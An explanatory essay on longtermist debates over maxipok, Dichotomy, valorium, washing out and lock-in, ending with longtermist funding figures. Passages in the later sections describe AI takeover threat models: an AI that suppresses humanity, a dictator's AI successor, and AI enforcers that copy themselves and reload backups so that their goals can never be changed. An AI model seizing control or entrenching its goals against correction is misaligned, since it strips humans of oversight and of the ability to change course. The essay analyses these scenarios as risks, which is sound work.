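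Forethought finds a historical reply more persuasive. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens had also seemed intractable, and there were few places to donate or work, but research and new organizations changed that. The precedent is encouraging, but those dangers threaten people's own lives, and advocates of rights for digital minds or fair rules for space won't be able to rely on self-preservation as a motive.

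Forethought guesses that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. But each range spans a factor of ten, so together they could shift the comparison as much as tenfold in either direction. With MacAskill's figures of 80% and 10%, where quality has 36 times the scale, work on quality could be 3.6 to 360 times as valuable as work on survival. With 65% and 50%, the range is about 0.2 to 19 times. Forethought acknowledges that the two guesses are connected, since people's lack of interest makes the problem both more neglected and harder to solve.

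All of this assumes that a surviving future would fall well short of the best. If surviving civilizations usually came close to it, with F at 95%, and the chance of survival were 80%, perfecting their quality would add only 4% of the best feasible value, while removing the risk of catastrophe would add 19%.

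## Whether futures fall into two groups, very good and nearly worthless

Improving the quality of futures in which humanity survives achieves little if nearly all of them will be close to the best anyway. Bostrom made a similar point when he told Beckstead that likely futures may divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi state the idea as a precise assumption called Dichotomy. They think many people rely on a view like this when they equate improving the long-term future with reducing existential risk.

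### From Dichotomy to maxipok

According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe is likely to be either near zero or near some high value, with very little probability in between. Our actions can shift probability from one group of futures to the other, but they cannot produce futures outside both.

Dichotomy doesn't by itself imply the precise version of maxipok, on which any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact. MacAskill and Assadi also assume that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the nearly worthless futures, and that differences in value within each group are very small compared with the gap between the groups.

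Suppose the best available action has an overall impact of M, and no action gains or loses more than 1% of M through its effect on quality. An action that achieves at least 90% of M then has an existential impact of at least 0.89M. No action can have an existential impact above 1.01M, because its overall impact would then exceed M. So every near-best action achieves at least

0.89 ÷ 1.01 = 88%

of the greatest possible existential impact, which is the figure MacAskill and Assadi suggest for "close to near-best".

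They call the added assumptions fairly innocuous and do not challenge them, but the one about differences within a hump has to be very strong. The derivation depends on how those differences compare with the gains we can actually make by reducing risk, which may be a tiny part of the distance between the humps. Suppose surviving futures are worth about 100 units, the chance of survival is 80%, and the best project raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, a gain of 0.1 units. For effects on quality to stay below 1% of this gain, no project can raise the average value of surviving futures by more than about one part in 80,000. That requires either that the high hump be extremely narrow or that we have almost no influence over where in it we end up.

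### Convergence on the best

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value will go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while those farther out escape, leaving nothing in between.

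In an extreme version of the view, almost all civilizations that avoid extinction end up as the same sort of society. This could happen because people inevitably work out what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution pushes every society towards one arrangement, which need not be ideal. Dichotomy would hold either way, since almost all futures without extinction would be worth about the same.

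Against this, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a single immortal dictator who controls the whole world. With no rivals, the dictator faces no evolutionary pressure, so the future depends mainly on what the dictator wants. The dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care. If moral knowledge always motivates the people who have it, a dictator attached to other goals has a reason never to acquire it. Ordinary societies could miss the best future in similar ways, through self-interest, a mistaken ideology or earlier decisions they can no longer reverse. People who understand cultural evolution well enough could also coordinate to resist it.

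The dictator is a convincing counterexample to the claim that survival leads to a near-best future. It is weaker evidence against Dichotomy, because a dictator's world could be nearly worthless and so belong in the lower group, as an existential catastrophe. The example counts against Dichotomy only if some dictators would create worlds of middling value, such as a comfortable but unadventurous civilization. Whether such a civilization has middling value or almost none depends on how much better the best future would be.

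A more careful argument for convergence starts from how people spend money. Suppose a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral goods. Economists call this quasilinear utility if each further unit of x brings less satisfaction than the one before, while each unit of y brings about the same. For example, let f(x) be 100 × ln(x) and g(y) be 0.01 × y. Another unit spent on oneself is then worth 100 ÷ x, which falls to 0.01 once x reaches 10,000. All further spending goes to moral goods. Someone with 20,000 units gives half of them away, and someone with 10 million gives 99.9%. If the moral preference is a hundred times weaker, the person with 10 million still gives 90%. In a rich enough civilization, even a faint wish to do good would therefore determine how people used most resources.

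MacAskill and Assadi reply that the argument shows only that most resources will go to whatever people want without limit, and those desires may have nothing to do with morality. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to own as much of the cosmos as they can for its own sake. Other desires have a limit for each person but not for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more wealth once they succeed, but when many people want this, each has to keep outdoing the others. People with moral aims may also be wrong about what is good, and might use whole galaxies to build temples to their god.

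A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper, defended part of the argument by distinguishing people who want to do whatever is right from people committed to a particular cause. People in the first group who are unsure what is right can share their evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their beliefs will converge. Sharing evidence would not reconcile someone who wants to help chickens with someone who wants to help cows. If the first group controlled most resources, futures in which humanity survives would tend to be alike, even if the group's shared beliefs were mistaken.

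The paper does not address this argument directly. But the best-known agreement theorem assumes that people start with the same prior probabilities, which may not be true of people who disagree about ethics. Its conclusion also applies only to those who take part in the pooling, and the dictator who avoids moral arguments would not take part.

### A low upper limit on value

Surviving futures could also be about equally good because there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most of them come close to it. One such view is bounded total utilitarianism. It adds up everyone's welfare as the ordinary theory does, then applies a function that always rises but never passes a fixed ceiling:

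V = f(total welfare)

If f is the hyperbolic tangent, for instance, a total of 3 units gives 99.5% of the maximum, so even a vastly larger future can add no more than the remaining 0.5%.

To show the appeal of a ceiling on value, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, without war or environmental destruction, and with very little animal suffering. They would not give up a guarantee of this world for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of any better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling on value explains their reluctance and also avoids a problem with very small probabilities. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss, so the expected prize is infinite. A person whose values have a ceiling need not pay an unlimited amount to play.

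However, the ceiling must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, yet high enough that the world is not close to it already. If the world were already close, there would be little to gain from a long future.

Bounded theories also violate separability, the principle that the best action now should not depend on how well things went in unrelated places and times. If ancient societies or distant aliens were happy enough to bring the universe close to its maximum value, improving our own future would be worth much less than if they were miserable. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that we should need to know about the aliens to decide what to do.

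They add that a bounded theory may have the same practical implications as an unbounded one. If the universe contains a very large population besides ours, we can change total welfare only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost a straight line over a small enough range. Adding twice as much welfare would then be worth almost twice as much, and futures in which humanity survives would no longer cluster near a ceiling in value.

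MacAskill and Assadi's reply works against some bounded theories but fails against others, depending on the shape of the curve relating welfare to value. Suppose one future contains 20 units of welfare and another contains 200, and value equals total welfare divided by total welfare plus one. If humanity is alone, these futures reach 95.2% and 99.5% of the maximum value, so both are near-best. If there are already a million units of welfare elsewhere, the larger future adds almost exactly ten times as much value as the smaller one. With the hyperbolic tangent, which MacAskill and Assadi give as an example, the two futures add practically the same amount of value whatever the background welfare, although that amount is tiny when the background is large.

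Their objection about negative value applies more widely. In a "common-sense infernotopia", the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. We can let this happen, or create a technology that has a probability p of ending civilization painlessly beforehand but will otherwise make the population of sufferers ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only if

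(1 − p) × 10 < 1

which means that p must exceed 90%. (The paper gives the condition as p below 0.1, which confuses the chance of preventing the hell with the chance of enlarging it.) If badness had a lower limit, then for a sufficiently terrible hell even a small chance of prevention would justify the risk of making it ten times larger. MacAskill and Assadi find it much more plausible that enlarging a hell always makes it substantially worse.

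But if goodness has a limit and badness does not, bad futures can differ enormously in value, and making one of them less bad might be the best thing we could do. Survival could also have negative expected value. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a common-sense utopia is near the limit of goodness, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. A probability of more than one in 10²² for that outcome would then outweigh near-certainty of the utopia, and following maxipok would do harm in expectation.

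A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred death could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten altruists. The point makes such futures less likely, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that their probability is below one in 10²². The calculation revives, for bad outcomes, the problem with tiny probabilities that the ceiling was meant to solve. Someone who adopted a bounded theory to avoid that problem has to limit badness too, or find another solution.

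### Extremely good uses of resources

Dichotomy might hold even if civilizations do not converge and value has no ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the physical process that generates the most pleasure per joule. Suppose it produces thousands of times more value than other likely uses of the same energy. Then a civilization that fills its galaxies with valorium has an enormously good future, while one that fills them with anything else, however pleasant, has a future worth almost nothing by comparison.

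They call the underlying claim "Extremity of the Best". To make it precise, they consider the probability distribution of efficiency, or value per unit of resources, over the ways in which a surviving civilization might use what it has. They then compare two parts of it:

- The ordinary good uses have positive value but fall short of 90% of the efficiency found at the 99.9th percentile.
- The best uses achieve at least 90% of the efficiency of the most efficient use in the distribution.

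Extremity of the Best is true if the ordinary good uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the best ones. For example, if the best uses produce 10,000 units of value per unit of resources, the ordinary ones must average less than 10. Dichotomy also requires that a civilization devoted to valorium be reasonably likely, which Extremity of the Best does not imply. Otherwise, very good futures would be too unlikely to form one of the two groups.

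MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, this does not show that futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because people do not arrange matter at random. Almost no arrangement of metal and rubber is a working car, but General Motors still makes cars. The relevant arrangements are the ones that future people are likely to make.

The shape of the distribution is hard to know. Efficiency can be negative, since people can use resources to create suffering, and physics limits how much value a given amount of matter and energy can produce. There is probably some extra weight at both ends, because a few people will deliberately maximize good and a smaller number might maximize bad. Showing that the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, is not enough either, because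 the size of the extremes depends on the spread. In a log-normal distribution, for example, the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the median if the logarithm of efficiency has a standard deviation of 1, about 480 times if it is 2, and over 10,000 times if it is 3. Extremity of the Best is harder to satisfy than these ratios suggest, because it uses averages, which a heavy tail pulls up.

Some people's accounts of their own lives suggest a very heavy tail. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, his claim makes the experience about 60 million times as good as ordinary life if the bliss lasts five seconds. In a preliminary survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half the respondents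 rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

By contrast, research on perception has found that our sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, a pattern known as a Weber–Fechner law. There is some evidence that pleasure does too. Under such a law, each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so making the stimulus a thousand times stronger adds only about ten times that amount. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if pleasure grows slowly within each kind of experience but differs greatly between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even though holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

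MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guarantee of ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. A reader who goes by expected value and prefers the guarantee must think the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best moments people have now. To remove the risk, MacAskill and Assadi replace the gamble with three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, which is close to the gamble's 0.1% chance. They think the guarantee is intuitively better in both cases, or at least that it is unclear which option is better.

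These intuitions are weak evidence about beings very different from us. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that evolution left us with more capacity for pain than for joy because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but can't improve them by a comparable amount that quickly. Minds without that history might have experiences as good as our worst pains are bad.

All this evidence concerns pleasure and pain, and other theories of value are even harder to apply. If satisfying preferences is what matters, we need to know whether a being that wants a wonderful life a thousand times more strongly than we do gains a thousand times as much from having it. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, we have no obvious way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is worth a thousand ordinary sunsets. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best, but they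 reject the other two defenses of Dichotomy, so it is the most promising of the three.

### Dividing resources

Their main reply is that even if valorium is vastly better than anything else, people may use only some of their resources to make it. Different groups could settle different parts of space, each with its own values. If the groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources and everything else is worth almost nothing, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. Other shares would put it anywhere from zero to 100%. Individuals might also split their own resources between moral and selfish purposes.

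People could influence these shares. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the valorium makers' share from 30% to 31% adds 0.8% of the best feasible value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point instead, with the share still at 30%, adds 0.3%. In this example, the increase in share is worth more than twice as much, even though it doesn't reduce existential risk.

Division among groups also weakens the argument from convergence if some groups start outside the range from which societies move toward the best future. It does less to weaken the argument from a low ceiling on value, because a modest share of all resources might be enough to reach the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the other groups might produce bad things as well as fail to produce good ones. If badness has no lower limit, the total could then fall anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

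Jordan Arel, who researches how humanity could work out how to reach its best achievable future, thinks that achieving most of the possible value requires a comprehensive process of reflection before anyone makes lasting decisions, and worries that humanity may not be patient enough for it. A similar comment on *Against Maxipok* expresses sympathy for Extremity of the Best, and predicts that a surviving civilization without such a process would probably end up not far above zero, because there are so many ways to lose most of the value. If five separate mistakes each halved the value of the future, only about 3% would remain. With such a process, people could achieve near-best value on whatever share of resources they used according to its results. On this view, the best future is extremely good, but outcomes still fall along a continuous range because that share could be any size.

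Another commenter argued that division could support Dichotomy if there were very many groups. Differences between territories would then average out, so surviving futures would all be worth about the same. The most important thing would be to avoid extinction before people divided up space. Suppose each group independently has a 30% chance of making valorium, and all have equal resources. On average, the groups that make valorium hold 30% of resources however many groups there are, but the standard deviation of that share is 23 percentage points with four groups and less than half a point with 10,000.

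The paper does not discuss this possibility. Its example of valorium makers and everyone else suggests a few large blocs, as the commenter noted. But even with many groups, averaging removes only the differences that are independent from group to group. If all the groups come from the same society and inherit its schools, religions or laws, a change to that society could raise each group's chance from 30% to 31%, and the average would rise by one percentage point even with 10,000 groups. Having many groups guarantees only that the surviving futures form a narrow cluster, but Dichotomy requires that we cannot move that cluster.

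### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection comes from uncertainty about all these questions. Suppose we think Dichotomy is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, the future has a 20% chance of being worth nothing and an 80% chance of being worth 100 units. If it is false, every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Averaging the two distributions gives a 40% chance of a value between 10 and 90, so the combined distribution is not dichotomous.

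MacAskill and Assadi point out that the average can still be dichotomous if the best futures are much better when Dichotomy is true than when it is false. In a modified version of the example, the best future is worth 100,000 units if Dichotomy is true but still only 100 if it is false. Everything from 0 to 100 is close to zero on this larger scale, so the futures that filled the gap become part of the low hump. A person who maximizes expected value should then act almost as though Dichotomy were certain. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether any of the three defenses implies such a difference in stakes.

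One possible argument for convergence is that civilizations will agree on the best future only if there are objective moral facts to discover, and that much less is at stake if there are none. MacAskill and Assadi set aside the claim about stakes and deny that moral facts would guarantee convergence, because people who expected a moral argument to change their minds could commit their resources to other purposes in advance or avoid hearing it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* disputed the claim about stakes. Quasi-realists, who explain moral judgments as expressions of attitude but still treat them as true or false, can hold that helping the poor matters just as much whether or not there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in.

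To work out how good the best futures are if value has a ceiling, we need a way to compare amounts of value between theories. One method treats the distance between a worthless outcome and the best possible one as the same on every theory, so the best future cannot be better on one theory than on another. Another treats a small, familiar difference as the same on every theory, such as the difference between the actual world and one identical except that you stubbed your toe today. MacAskill and Assadi consider five methods and find that none makes the best outcomes better if value has a low ceiling than if it does not.

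Extremity of the Best is the difficult case because it could dominate the calculation even if it is probably false. This could happen if we assume that theories agree on how bad a stubbed toe is, since the best future is then worth many more stubbed toes on a theory where valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods. It could also happen if we scale the theories so that the value of possible outcomes varies equally on each.

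MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning applies to factors larger than a thousand. Valorium might be 100,000 times better than ordinary goods on a more extreme theory, and ten billion times better on a still more extreme one. They think it would be irrational to consider each theory a hundred times less likely than the one before. In the table, each theory has a tenth of the probability of the one above it.

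| How many times better valorium is | Probability | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 1 million |

The contributions grow without end, so the expected value of the best use of resources is undefined, like the expected prize in the St. Petersburg game. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that these methods of comparison give too much weight to extreme theories. They also note that however good valorium is, people could still divide resources between it and other things.

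A longtermist who rejects a calculation because an unlikely possibility dominates it may have to reject Beckstead's estimate too. Nearly all of its expected 10 billion years came from a one in ten thousand chance of a very long future. One can rule out probabilities that shrink too slowly as the stakes rise and still accept Beckstead's figure, but there is no agreed cutoff. The reply about dividing resources is safer because it does not depend on settling this.

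### What a rule of thumb needs

Even a little doubt about Dichotomy is enough to refute the precise version of maxipok. Suppose we are 95% confident in Dichotomy, and the best project for reducing risk is worth 2 units. Improving institutions adds nothing if Dichotomy is true and 10 units if it is false, so it is worth 0.5 units in expectation. A project that makes this improvement and also achieves three-quarters of the risk reduction is worth 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 units. It ties for best overall but achieves only 75% of the greatest existential impact, so the precise version fails. Someone who followed maxipok and chose the first project would still get the full 2 units.

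Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on existential hope, made a related objection to the forum summary. He called it a "type error" to describe maxipok as false, since a heuristic can only be more or less useful than the alternatives (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, EA Forum). He also doubted that he had ever believed anything as strong as the precise version.

Cotton-Barratt wrote that the rule itself can't be true or false, unlike "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly all impartial consequentialists should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. He had argued against that claim, while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics might work better. He thought the full paper was more careful than the summary because it openly replaces Bostrom's principle with a more exact one.

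He also thought they needed such an extreme form of Dichotomy only because they had chosen such a strong form of maxipok. He found a weaker form more plausible. On this view, if something becomes permanent, predictably affects the total value of the future and moves us away from the best outcomes, then in most cases it leaves a world less than 10% as good as the one we would otherwise have had. These lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

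Suppose there are ten equally likely lock-ins. Nine would each leave 5% of the future's value, and the tenth would leave half. The nine catastrophes account for about 94% of the expected loss, so a person who worked only on preventing catastrophes would be addressing nearly all of the problem.

The paper does not directly answer this weaker view, and because it takes no position on Extremity of the Best, it does not rule the view out. If valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives, most lock-ins that exclude it leave far less than 10% of the attainable value. Division of resources is a counterexample to the claim that every bad lock-in is a catastrophe, but Cotton-Barratt claims only that most are. The weaker view also leaves open which lock-ins people can influence. If the one that loses half the future's value were twenty times easier to prevent than the other nine, it would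 be the better one to work on, but someone following maxipok would ignore it.

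## Whether anything short of extinction has lasting effects

Longtermists who compare survival with quality have mostly assumed that improvements in quality last. If those improvements fade, survival comes first even if Dichotomy is false and futures can have any value from worthless to excellent.

Longtermists call this fading "washing out". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes it as one of the most common objections to working on the quality of the future. People who raise the objection often add that extinction is an exception, because its effects could last. This gives them a second reason to put survival first, one that does not depend on how surviving futures differ in value.

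### States that tend to last

Greaves and MacAskill treat washing out as an objection to strong longtermism in general. According to the washing-out hypothesis, the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks so quickly over time that their near-term effects decide which is better. The actual effects need not shrink. As in Parfit's case of the community and its resources, a choice today can eventually change the identity of everyone who is born. But we usually have no idea whether such effects will be good or bad, so they don't give us a reason to choose one action over another. Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for some decisions but deny that it holds when a society decides how to spend its resources.

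They reply by describing a situation in which effects would last. A persistent state is a set of possible conditions of the world that the world, once in any of them, will probably stay within for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world may soon settle into either. If we can now make the better one more likely, the benefit will last about as long as the states do.

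Extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would have almost no chance of evolving again. They also count humanity's continued existence as one, because it could last so long.

Their other main examples involve artificial superintelligence. In one, an AI system takes over the world and kills or permanently suppresses humans. In the other, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate everyone else. AI police and an AI army prevent rebellion, and before the leader dies he hands power to an AI successor that shares his goals. He might program the goals directly, let the system learn them from his behavior, or have it emulate a scan of his brain. Either future could be large and long-lasting. More resources help with almost any goal, so the rulers would have reason to settle other stars and create a large workforce, possibly of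 AI systems whose own welfare matters. Greaves and MacAskill add in a note that people could also try to influence the values the world converges on, or to reduce the risk of a totalitarian world government.

If any of these examples is realistic, extinction is not the only event with lasting effects. But the two main ones do little to undermine maxipok. When Greaves and MacAskill estimate the benefits of work on AI, they consider catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, and preventing those is already part of maxipok. A counterexample to maxipok would have to be a persistent state that is only moderately worse than the alternatives, like the unfair but tolerable constitution in one of Beckstead's examples of path dependence.

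### The rate at which later events cancel a difference

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a mathematical model of washing out. He considers projects that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on how much better that state is, how far the project raises its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. Lasting differences that matter are much harder to find than trivial ones. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, for example, can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years and would not have been there otherwise.

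The model begins 1,000 years from now. A project raises by p the chance that the world is in the better state at that point. After that, "nullifying events" happen at an average rate of r per year, and the first one cancels the project's effect. For work to prevent extinction, a nullifying event could be a later catastrophe that kills everyone anyway, or the appearance of another civilization that would have taken our place.

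If humanity never leaves the solar system, and the better state is worth v more per year than the worse one, the project is worth

p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

where T is the time left for civilization and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by time t. When r is large enough for an event to be nearly certain before T, this is approximately p × v ÷ r.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Reducing the risk of extinction would, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise the chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get this figure, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, then calculates the share of that labor that $1 million would buy. He takes civilization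 on Earth to be worth 6 billion healthy years of life per year. The risk project then wins only if

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r > 10,000

which means that r must be below about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years.

Tarsney's other version of the model assumes that humanity settles space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Its resources grow with the cube of time, apart from a slowdown once it has filled the Milky Way. The risk project is now the better option if r is below about 0.000135, or fewer than one event every 7,400 years. The table converts his results for both versions into years of healthy life.

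| Average time between nullifying events | Gain if humanity stays on Earth | Gain if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |

Tarsney's inputs are cautious. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and future civilization in the solar system were worth 100 times as much per year as today's, the risk project would have the higher expected value even if civilization stayed on Earth and a nullifying event occurred every 170 years or so. He also shows that small probabilities of space settlement and of a very stable civilization are enough to give the risk project the higher expected value, though he worries about relying on them.

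The table also matters for the choice between survival and quality. Tarsney suggests that reforms of institutions or values may have a higher r than work on existential risk, because later people can undo them fairly easily, or make the same reforms themselves if we don't. Suppose a reform and a reduction in extinction risk have equal values of p and v, but nullifying events happen every 10,000 years for the reform and every 100,000 years for survival. Reducing the risk is then worth 10 times as much as the reform if humanity stays on Earth, and 10,000 times as much if it settles space, where most of the value comes late.

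Survival does not always have such a large advantage over reform, because a later extinction would end the benefits of both. If such catastrophes happen every 10,000 years on average, and the reform's reversal or independent adoption is equally frequent, its benefits last half as long as those of survival. The reform is then worth half as much as survival if humanity stays on Earth, and about a sixteenth as much if it settles space. The gap widens as later catastrophes become rarer and the expected future becomes longer.

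Tarsney's claim about institutions is an intuition, and he does not estimate r for them. Uncertainty about r favors reform. Suppose a reform has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting 100 million. Its expected duration is about a million years, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. Anyone who dismisses such a reform because its effects would fade therefore needs to be very confident that they could not become permanent.

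### Why persistence skepticism does not support maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi use "persistence skepticism" for the view that only the extinction of human-originating civilization has lasting effects. On this view, the effects of even world wars, global dictatorships and radical changes in values eventually disappear. In *Beyond Existential Risk* they observe that even if the view is correct, it justifies only a narrower principle than maxipok. Under this principle, which they call Max-PS, altruists should maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives.

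Maxipok and Max-PS have different implications for work on AI. If AI systems killed every human and went on to build cities, do research and settle other stars, human-originating civilization would still exist. Such a takeover would therefore not count as the kind of extinction to prevent under Max-PS, although under maxipok it is an existential catastrophe if it destroys most of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a follower of Max-PS would not work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. Ord ranks that problem as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. Under Max-PS, work to prevent a permanent dictatorship would also lose its long-term justification, because civilization would still exist.

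Anyone who regards an AI takeover as a permanent loss accepts that something other than the end of civilization can have permanent effects. A skeptic might reply that the loss is that a civilization of AI systems could be worthless, for example because none of them is conscious. But this is a reason to prevent a takeover for the sake of the long-term future only if the civilization would stay worthless. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, the systems' goals and their lack of consciousness should not last either.

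Someone defending maxipok on grounds of persistence would have to argue that drastic losses last but moderate ones fade. This could be true if only an oppressive regime could prevent all later correction, while freer societies would notice and fix their mistakes. Most lasting flaws would then be severe, as in Cotton-Barratt's view that most harmful lock-ins leave less than a tenth of the future's value. Whether this is plausible depends on how a lock-in would happen.

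### Two routes to lock-in

MacAskill and Assadi define lock-in as entering a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or a condition that leads to such a state. They think this is reasonably likely to happen this century, and at least as likely as extinction. They describe two main ways it could happen.

The first involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every domain. AGI systems might set up institutions that perpetuate themselves, or people might write a constitution and use AGI to enforce it. Human institutions change partly because officials die and their successors have different ideas. An AI enforcer could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and reload an earlier version to check that its goals had not changed. MacAskill and Assadi credit Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman with the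 argument that such a system could maintain a constitution indefinitely.

A world government could also use the same technology to enforce a mostly good constitution with one unfair clause that nobody can amend. The enforcement would work equally well whether the clause reduced the future's value by 5% or by 95%, which is a problem for the idea that only drastic flaws last.

The second route is the initial division of resources outside the solar system. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. An attacker would struggle to aim at precise targets from light-years away, and defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust or credibly threaten to destroy the resources if attacked. If so, whoever settles a system first might keep it indefinitely, which could preserve the original division. The summary *Against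 Maxipok* allows that groups could still trade territory or influence.

Secure borders do not by themselves preserve values. A group that nobody can conquer can still change its mind, have a revolution, or raise children who disagree with it. If every group's values eventually drifted in the same way, it would not matter much who had settled where. The initial division of territory can permanently affect the quality of the future only if the groups' values also stay different, perhaps because AI enforces them within each territory. The second route may therefore depend on something like the first.

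Temporary events could also have permanent effects by influencing a later lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who first secures power for 10 years, uses that time to extend their rule by another 20, and gains access to AGI within those 20 years. If each of these two steps has a 50% chance of succeeding, a 10-year dictatorship has a 25% chance of becoming permanent. The fall of past dictatorships is weak evidence about this case, because no earlier dictator had AGI.

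Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists further developments that could make effects extremely persistent, including the first immortal beings and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. MacAskill writes there that he is not very confident such events will occur.

### Whether AI rulers would stay the same

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that even AI rulers with fixed values would keep acting on them in the same way. New evidence could change their views about how to achieve their goals, and new experience could change their concepts. A system told to protect human flourishing might, after centuries among new kinds of minds, mean something quite different by "human" or "flourishing". The commenter added that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, and that random actions could occasionally let the world escape a lock-in.

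Reloading an old copy would not fully solve this problem. If the copy learned everything its successor had learned, its concepts might shift in the same way. Without that knowledge, it might be unable to judge whether the successor was still faithful to the original goal. A ruler could avoid the dilemma by refusing to learn about certain subjects, but it might then be less able to deal with new dangers.

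Drift does not necessarily erase the effects of a better start, though. In a note, Tarsney considers moral values that improve or worsen by one step with equal probability in each period. If we raise their starting point from 2 to 3, their expected level is one step higher at every later time, even though their actual level becomes hard to predict. The benefit fades only if something makes values with different starting points converge, such as a pull toward a common level or limits on how far values can move. If the values of AI systems wander over a vast range, as the commenter imagines, the benefit could either last or fade.

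Even a lock-in that eventually fails can matter if it lasts long enough. In a billion-year future in which every year is worth the same, the strong world government's 5% loss of quality would outweigh the benefit of removing a 1% extinction risk if the loss lasted more than 200 million years. If the risk were 0.01%, 2 million years would be enough. Both periods would have to be longer if most of the value came late, after humanity had settled space.

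## Where longtermist money and effort went

Bostrom remarked in print in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had "focused exclusively" on human extinction. He did not count papers or grants, so this was an informed observer's impression. Most of the later figures come from effective altruism, a movement that includes many longtermists and whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. These figures show that longtermists put far more into preventing catastrophes than into improving the futures in which humanity survives. It is less clear how much of the work on catastrophes was about extinction.

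### Three purposes

Longtermist work can have any of three purposes:

- Preventing extinction, for example by stopping an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone.
- Preventing other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship that destroys most of humanity's potential.
- Improving surviving futures in ways that fall short of preventing an existential catastrophe, for example by making the division of resources in space somewhat fairer.

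Funders classify grants by subject, such as AI or biosecurity, and rarely by these three purposes. Work on a single subject can serve all three.

### Grants by subject

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks. The table lists the amounts it committed, taken from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

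| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

The AI figures cover technical research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people to work on the problem. AI received more than five times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

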